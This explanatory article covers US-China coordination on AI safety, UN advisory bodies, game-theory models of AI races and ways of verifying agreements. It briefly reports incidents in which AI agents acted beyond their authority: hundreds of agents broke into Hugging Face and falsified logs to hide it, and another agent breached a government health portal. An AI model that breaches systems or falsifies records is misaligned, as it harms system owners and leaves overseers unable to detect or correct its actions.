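# International coordination on AI safety among rival states and the role of UN advisory bodies

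## The states, the risks they share and the UN bodies involved

International coordination on AI safety is the effort by governments to agree on how to build, test and use artificial intelligence (AI) so that it does not cause serious harm across borders. Agreement is hardest between rivals. The United States and China are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, and both governments treat a lead as a source of economic and military strength. Yet both would suffer if such a system escaped its operators' control or helped a terrorist group plan an attack, whichever country it came from.

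Since 2023, the United Nations (UN) has appointed groups of experts to describe AI and its dangers, hoping that governments working from the same evidence will agree on more. It cannot tell either rival what to build. Whether this approach can work depends on what rivals have reason to promise each other and whether governments act on advice they are free to ignore.

### Who builds frontier AI

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026, reports that in 2025 US institutions produced 59 "notable" AI models (a wider class than frontier models), Chinese institutions produced 35, and institutions in the rest of the world produced 13. It also reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI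 clusters (banks of linked chips used to train and run models) that year, while China had 15% and all other countries had 10%.

The Panel took its model counts from Stanford University's AI Index, but *The Global AI Landscape*, a summary of the index on the trade site AI-Radar, gives different counts of 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. Neither account explains the difference, though the ratio is about five to three in both. The computing shares cover only clusters that researchers know about, so they omit any that a government or company keeps secret.

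The United States has five times as much computing power as China, but its models are not comparably more capable. According to MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, the AI Index put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026, after the two countries had traded the lead several times in a little over a year. Newer models may have changed that. President Trump claimed a far larger lead in September, "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

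Other countries matter mostly as suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. The Panel estimates that each has at least 80% of its world market. France, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea have their own AI developers, but these are far behind the leaders. Most of the UN's 193 members depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect, which partly explains why so many of them want the UN involved.

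Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. A government that makes a commitment about frontier AI is therefore mostly promising how companies will behave, and it needs a way to make them comply.

### Risks that cross borders

Three dangers give rival states a reason to talk. The first is misuse by non-state groups. Criminals or terrorists can use a system built in one country against people in another, for fraud, cyberattacks or, at worst, making a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, does things its operators did not authorise and cannot readily stop. The third is the use of AI in military decisions. Armed forces might act on a mistaken machine judgement before anyone has checked it, and the other side might take the result for a deliberate attack.

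The evidence for these risks is uneven. On biological misuse, the Scientific Panel found that AI is steadily lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Agents acting without authority have already caused incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two from 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but the Australian case shows how one country's agent can create a problem for another government without anyone intending it.

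### What states can promise each other

A joint safety commitment is an undertaking by two or more states to limit, test, report on or keep human control over AI, whether or not it is legally binding. These commitments range from mere statements to real sacrifices, and are best ranked by what a state gives up to keep them.

A shared statement is the easiest kind of agreement for rival states to make, because neither has to show the other anything to keep it. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). "Taking part" could mean a commander who deliberates for an hour or an officer who presses a button. The promise may become difficult to keep only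 later, if a government wants a fully autonomous weapon and has to break its word publicly.

Exchanging information requires more of states, because they must share what they know. Bessent expects the United States and China to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. A state that shares its method for finding a dangerous ability also reveals which abilities worry it, and perhaps which ones its own models have. Trump's remark in September, quoted by CBS News, suggests reluctance to share: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

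With incident notice, a state agrees to warn the other when something has gone wrong. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for such warnings, the incident channel. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A state that makes this promise therefore needs some new regulation at home and has to admit failures to a rival, including failures that show where its systems are weak. Statements, exchanges and notices are all confidence-building measures, modest steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting what it can build.

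Joint testing lets outsiders examine an AI system directly. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic. The same exercise would be riskier for rivals than for these allies. Evaluators can look for hidden dishonesty in a model by reading its internal activity, but the Scientific Panel points out that independent evaluators need deeper access to a closed model to do this. For the United States and China, that could mean giving the other side's specialists access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model as their own.

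Limits on development rank at the top, because they require a state to forgo something it could have built. Trump has ruled this out for AI, saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", so the example has to come from nuclear arms control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002, barred it and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each gave up a capability at once and would have fallen behind if the other had cheated, so such limits depend heavily on verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

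### The UN organs and what their decisions bind

Almost everything the UN has done on AI has gone through organs that cannot compel a state to do anything.

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Its resolutions on the conduct of states are recommendations, which even governments that voted for them may ignore. Its decisions on the UN's internal affairs, such as the budget and appointments, are binding. The United States demanded a recorded vote on the Scientific Panel's members and lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The 40 experts could therefore take up their posts despite US opposition, but no American agency has to act on what they write.

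Agreement on AI in the Assembly has weakened. The Assembly adopted its first AI resolution by consensus in March 2024, according to Wang's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (2026). That July, a Chinese text on helping developing countries had the support of 140 states, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Drafts usually go through one of the Assembly's committees before the full membership votes. In November 2026 the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the Scientific Panel and the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance by only 79 votes to 57. Vedomosti reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47. Russia's deputy ambassador said that Western states objected mainly to passages on sharing technology. If he is right, the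 vote does not reliably show what those states think of expert advice.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, the Security Council's decisions bind every UN member, and the Council can back them with sanctions or force. Five of its fifteen members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can each veto a decision. The Council is the only UN organ with the legal power to impose a limit on frontier AI, but it cannot impose one on the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, against their will. The two also disagree on whether there should be limits. At a Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

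The Secretary-General, António Guterres, runs the UN's staff but has no authority over states. He can bring people together, make proposals and draw attention to issues. In 2023 he convened the first UN expert group on AI governance, the High-level Advisory Body. He also drew up the list of 40 names for the Scientific Panel from more than 2,600 candidates, in a process the United States called "non-transparent" (AP, 2026).

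Two specialised agencies helped review those candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with radio spectrum and technical standards, and UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture. Such agencies are separate organisations with their own founding treaties, members and budgets. Some of their rules are binding, such as the ITU's Radio Regulations, but UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI is not.

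### Advising, negotiating and regulating

An advisory body consists of experts who serve as individuals and write reports. The Scientific Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it may describe what researchers know about AI agents escaping control, but it does not tell governments to ban them. It can publish findings that a powerful member state dislikes. The resolution that created it limits it to non-military matters, so it cannot cover the use of AI in military decisions.

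In a negotiating forum, government representatives try to agree on a text that states can then accept or refuse. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision, are the longest-running example in this field. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the issue back to 2013 and discusses with Goldberg a recent setback to hopes of a binding treaty. The small Russian news site 72news.ru reports in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) that the discussion has slipped to 2028. Such a forum can produce law, which a panel of experts cannot, but it may go years without producing anything.

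A regulator makes or applies rules and punishes those who break them. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand information from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and fine them. No UN body has such powers over AI. The High-level Advisory Body (the UN AI Advisory Body for short) complained in its final report of 2024 that compliance "often rests on voluntarism".

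The United States confused these roles when it objected to the Scientific Panel. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate," AP reported, but the Panel has no power to dictate anything. Her objection makes more sense as a prediction, because an agreed account of the risks could become the starting point for negotiations that Washington does not want.

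The Panel is easy to confuse with the Global Dialogue and the International AI Safety Report. The Global Dialogue is a meeting, open to all member states and other participants, where governments discuss AI without negotiating a treaty. The International AI Safety Report is a separate expert assessment that grew out of a British-hosted summit in 2023. More than 100 experts wrote its second edition, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel.

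### Dates from 2023 to November 2026

- October 2023: Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- March 2024: The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI.
- September 2024: The High-level Advisory Body published its final report, and UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI.
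- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- August 2025: The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- Late 2025: The Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with the United States and Russia against, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.
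- February 2026: The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members.
- July 2026: The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on the 1st, and the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on the 6th and 7th.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up the incident channel.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen.
- 24 November 2026: The Second Committee approved the Russian draft, which goes to the full Assembly in December.

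## How rivalry changes the incentive to commit to safety

A government that promises to slow down or to share what it knows risks that its rival will not do the same. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, sums up the usual argument against promising as "if we don't build it, then they will". Whether that argument holds depends on what each side expects to gain by building it first and how likely it thinks a disaster is. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work this out.

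### Two games

In the simplest version, two states each choose to race or to hold back. Racing means putting speed ahead of safety to build very powerful AI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs in Table 1 to describe how advocates of racing see the choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. State A's payoff comes first in each cell, and the numbers show only how each state ranks the outcomes.

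Table 1. The prisoner's dilemma

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Promising to hold back does not help, because if A believes B's promise, A gains by breaking its own, and B knows this.

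The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who must work together to catch a stag, though either can catch a hare alone.

Table 2. The stag hunt

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing against a state that holds back is now worth 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. A promise to hold back can hold, because a state that trusts the other's promise has no reason to break its own. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma.

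With the payoffs in Table 2, A does better by holding back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind is worth −3 to A instead of 0, the threshold rises to 80%. So a government can prefer mutual restraint, know that its rival prefers it too, and still race for fear of being left behind. Confidence-building measures and verification can reduce that fear.

They cannot make a promise hold in the prisoner's dilemma on their own, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other was holding back. The promise also needs a penalty for racing, and any penalty between 1 and 2 would turn the game in Table 1 into a stag hunt. States that deal with each other for decades can threaten to retaliate later, but the threat is empty if the winner can dictate everything that follows. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change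 the payoffs once states think their survival is at stake.

### What turns one game into the other

Whether a state is tempted to race depends mostly on its beliefs about W, the value of winning alone, and d, the chance that racing ends in a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. Racing against a restrained rival is worth (1 − d) × W. If mutual restraint is still worth 3, racing tempts a state only when (1 − d) × W is more than 3. A disaster risk above 25% removes the temptation if W is 4, but the risk must be above 50% if W is 6 and above 90% if W is 30. A leader who thinks the winner will run the world may therefore accept a risk of disaster that a leader who expects an ordinary commercial lead would find far too high.

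*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps that differ on roughly these two numbers. Believers in the dominance doctrine think the first state to build superintelligence could control it and easily disarm everyone else. They therefore assume a huge W and a small d, which produces the prisoner's dilemma. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of such a system, so they assume a high d and a low W. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many jobs without overturning the balance of power. Two governments that believed this might both prefer to go fast.

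The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts without a prisoner's dilemma, because two players who both develop AI unsafely get 2 each per round, while two who both develop it safely get 1 each. But unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the risk they have built up. Once p passes about 13%, both would be better off playing safe, although unsafe play still earns a player more in every round. A fairly small risk therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma, and it takes a larger risk or a smaller prize to remove it.

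Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two payoffs in Table 1 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. They lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff for winning alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that a lead would bring control over the loser. Their conclusion holds only in the sense that racing is no longer strictly dominant. Against a restrained rival, A now gets 3 whether it races or not, and against a racing rival it still does better by racing. A never does worse by racing, so a nervous government would still race. A has a positive reason to keep its promise only if the payoff for winning alone falls below 3, as it does in Table 2.

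*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises the problem of the "suicide region," a phrase from its subtitle. If a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, the harm counts the same whether a player moves now or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. A greater danger then deters nobody and only widens the range of conditions in which players race even though they expect to lose by it.

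This contradicts Katzke and Futerman only if restraint has no effect on the rival. If B will race whatever A does, A faces the same danger either way and may as well try to win. If A's restraint makes B likely to hold back, it removes the danger, and a higher risk of disaster gives A more reason to hold back. Warnings about catastrophe should therefore persuade a government to stop racing only if it also believes that its rival would stop. An agreement to share the winner's gains may work even where such warnings fail, because it lowers W directly.

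Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have modelled the race in different ways. Abraham, Kavner and Moon treat it as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a case for a moratorium based on self-interest. These models show what would follow if governments held certain beliefs, but they are not evidence of what real governments believe.

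The same two states may also have different incentives to keep different promises. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That seems roughly right for the United States and China. Either might gain a lot by ignoring a limit on training models while the other obeys it, but neither gains much by being the only one to skip tests for dangerous abilities.

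### A model of cutting corners

Real developers choose how much care to take, as well as whether to race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how much care to take.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins; if e is 1, it finds a rival's victory as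 bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. They are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ.
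- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n.

A team has no reason to change its safety level, s, when the gain from cutting safety equals the loss. This happens when s·e/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(n·e). Teams settle at this level because a team above it gains by cutting safety, while a team below it would lose more than it gained by cutting further. If μ is greater than n·e, the formula gives a number above 1, and the teams choose full safety.

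In the model, when μ = 1 and enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, while five each choose 0.4 and still face a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Table 3 applies their formulas to the same cases.

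Table 3. Chance of disaster when μ = 1

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information raises the danger in every row of the table. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams, Δ. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level s only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. This is worth doing only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety level is at most Δ/e, which is close to zero when the two teams are almost equally capable.

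Skill reduces this effect but does not remove it. With μ = 2, two teams at full enmity have no chance of disaster if they know neither team's capability, a 33% chance if each knows only its own, and a 42% chance if both capabilities are public.

The information in the model concerns how close each team is to winning. The teams cannot use it to strike a bargain or to punish a team that cuts corners, and it does not change their enmity. The model leaves out knowledge of whether a rival has kept its safety promise. It therefore does not show that rivals should keep secrets from each other, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and so of agreements.

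Most of the other results depend on two assumptions: that one team wins the whole prize, and that every added precaution slows a team down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the second assumption, at least for regulation, arguing that clear rules often reduce uncertainty and help companies develop products. If he is right, teams have less reason to skimp on safety than the formula implies. But the teams in the model know exactly how dangerous their choices are, and a team that underestimated the danger would take even fewer precautions.

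### Relative gains

International relations scholars have long discussed enmity as a concern for relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states can never ignore this comparison because no government stands above them, so a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. He described a state's satisfaction as its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, where k grows with mistrust.

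In the stag hunt in Table 2, mutual restraint is still worth 3, because the two sides gain equally. Racing alone is now worth 2 + 2k, since the racer also values being 2 ahead. If k is above 0.5, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This limits what shared scientific evidence can do. Even if the technology stays the same and two governments agree on every fact about the dangers of AI, they could lose the ability to make a promise to each other simply because they trust each other less.

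Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. A state that turns down a good deal because its partner would gain slightly more falls behind the states that do make deals. When only two powers matter, there are no others to fall behind, and any advantage one gains over the other counts in full. The United States and China, which together have most of the known computing power, come close to this case.

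Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that two teams are safer than five when no team knows its own capability or any other team's. The results are compatible if enmity can vary, because safety in the formula depends on the number of teams (n) multiplied by enmity (e). Two teams at full enmity therefore choose the same level of safety as five teams at an enmity of 0.4. If facing a single opponent makes a state two and a half times as hostile, the benefit of having fewer competitors disappears.

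Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states care whether a rival gains more than they do only when the rival could use its gains to attack them. Where war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, even distrustful states can cooperate. On this view, nuclear weapons should reduce the fear of falling behind in AI, unless AI could defeat them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays on superintelligence were reportedly read by US policymakers, believes it could. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would protect the deterrents. No experiment can settle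 this disagreement, which affects states' incentives more than almost anything else in the debate.

### The case for keeping a lead

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States should stay well ahead of China, because a "healthy lead" could give it time for safety work. A country two years ahead could spend six months making a dangerous system safe and still be in front. He also expects a lead to make China willing to negotiate. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington could offer non-interference and a share of the benefits, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI because it had no better option. Bessent made a milder version of this point in May 2026, when he said that talks with China were possible because the United States was ahead.

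The race model supports the claim by advocates of racing that a larger lead allows more safety. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 0.6 allows 0.6. Advocates of racing have other good arguments. Safety researchers need advanced systems to study and may need those systems' help with the research, so slowing down could slow safety work too. A state that holds back while its rival races also gets the worst result in both games.

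By the same formula, though, halving the runner-up's enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. A policy that widens the lead but makes the runner-up more hostile may therefore not improve safety. For instance, chip export controls could leave safety unchanged if they doubled both the American lead and China's enmity.

A lead gives a country time for safety work only if it lasts. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a capable state could steal a leading model's weights, or train its own model on the leader's outputs. It is hard to say how much time a benchmark gap of two or three percent would provide. If the lead of a year or more that Trump claimed in September exists, it would provide a good deal of time.

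Aschenbrenner argues that AI will soon speed up AI research itself, so that even a few months' lead could become decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people are most likely to lose control of AI during this same period. If they are right, the leading state would have the least reason to trust its own systems when its advantage over its rival was greatest.

Rendall and colleagues question whether the leading state would use its lead to work on safety at all. They argue that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. A government that fears losing its lead has much the same reason to skimp on safety as one that is behind.

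There is little evidence on whether a lead in AI gives a country bargaining power. The United States agreed to the incident channel with China while claiming to be far ahead, as Bessent's view would predict. But the agreement came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave both countries another reason to talk. A channel for warnings also requires China to give up very little. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept lasting inferiority, which would be much harder to negotiate.

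### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race exposes the United States to three dangers: China might win, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of what they build.

Rivalry increases the danger of losing control of AI, and haste is only part of the reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them. Even if AI were obedient, a government could still misuse it, and a frightened rival could still attack to keep it from being finished.

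An attack of that kind is a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt it would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre could be suicidal. Yet the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more dangerous.

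Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race. Under their scheme of "mutual assured AI malfunction", each state would be ready to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow a race for a while. But better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without huge data centres. If projects also became too secure for covert sabotage, states could stop them only with missiles.

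Winning the race could itself be dangerous. Aschenbrenner, with China in mind, worries that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also put a dictator in power in the United States. Whoever controlled a system capable of dominating other countries could use it against people at home.

A supporter of racing can accept all of this and still argue that, if China is going to race, the dangers exist anyway. On this view, an American effort adds a little to them but reduces the chance that China will dominate the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. They deny that any rival is certain to, and they think that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

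Some writers point out that the United States and China did not act as if they were in an AI race in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies released the weights of many leading models. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, the United States could start a race because it wrongly believes China is already racing, and China could then join out of fear.

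Abiri's evidence from China makes this harder to accept in full. In 2018 Xi told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI is a commanding height in the competition between major powers. Ó hÉigeartaigh may still be right about the narrower claim, because a country can compete hard in AI without trying to be first to superintelligence. But American officials did not invent the rivalry, and public statements cannot rule out a secret programme.

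### Race talk and rules at home

Politicians and companies also use the idea of a race to argue against regulation in their own countries. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. That year, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements a threat to American leadership. OpenAI told the federal government that state laws on AI could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters said it was needed to avoid losing to China.

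Something similar has happened in China, though outsiders know less about how its government reaches decisions. Its draft rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before launching a service. The final version of July 2023 dropped blanket licensing but kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and strict controls on content. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over foreign competitors.

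Abiri documents how often people make the race argument, but that does not prove the argument decides what governments do. Companies that dislike regulation would oppose it even if China had no AI industry, and the American moratorium failed even though its supporters appealed to the race. More plausibly, talk of a race with China gives opponents of regulation a patriotic reason to add to their commercial ones.

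This affects what the two countries can promise each other. The incident channel, for instance, depends on companies reporting to their own governments. Suppose Congress rejects a law requiring American companies to report, on the grounds that it would help China win. Even if the president meant the promise to warn China, Beijing would have good reason to doubt that the United States could keep it.

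## What rivals can share and how they can check each other

Beijing could settle that doubt if it could see for itself what American companies were doing. But a government that opens its laboratories to a rival may give away the lead it is trying to protect. Rivals therefore must work out which kinds of cooperation are safe, and how closely they can check each other without revealing too much.

### A test for safe sharing

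Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify risks that a state should weigh before it works on AI safety with a rival. They come down to three questions:

- Would the work make AI more capable, either everywhere or mainly in the rival's hands?
- Would it expose sensitive information, such as weak points in the power grid?
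- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software?

The permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, is an example of a technology that rivals could share safely. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for it. The lock did not make a weapon more powerful, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States benefited too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war.

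Bucknall and colleagues apply their test to four areas of research and judge verification methods and shared protocols to be safer than evaluations and infrastructure. They do not say that rivals should avoid the riskier two.

Research on verification does little for a rival's capabilities, because a way of proving how much computing power a company used to train a model does not improve the model. The research can reveal secrets, however, if it depends on detailed knowledge of a country's chips. A state that helps design the checking equipment could also build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

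Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal much. The danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

The risk of cooperating on evaluations, which test what a model can do, depends on the subject. A joint test for biased answers exposes little, but a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks may require secret knowledge of a country's defences. Methods that improve a model's performance during a test can also make it more useful afterwards. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when prompted to think step by step, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products.

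Infrastructure means shared computers and software. A computing cluster that two countries built for safety experiments could also be used to train a dangerous model, and either partner could tamper with the cluster. Software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, is much less sensitive.

Researchers made these judgements without measuring the risks or comparing the benefits, and an area may be safe only because little depends on it. The judgement on verification also concerns research into methods, which two countries can do without opening a working data centre. Using the methods is more intrusive, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees how its owner guards them.

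More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, took a similar view at a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They agreed that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for customers. They named verification and risk-management standards as good areas for cooperation, and were more hopeful than Bucknall and colleagues about evaluations. They also wanted hardware that would let a state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing trade secrets.

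Participants in the Singapore meeting drew on Bucknall and colleagues' work, and some people, including Yoshua Bengio, contributed to both, so the meeting is not independent support for the test. But it shows that employees of competing American and Chinese companies can agree on a research agenda. Academics from the two countries have cooperated for longer. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign author.

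### Checking a limit on AI training

A limit on AI development needs far more checking than a shared definition does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe in unusual detail how such checks might work. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, and believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it until scientists knew how to do so safely. They accepted that neither government was then worried enough to sign.

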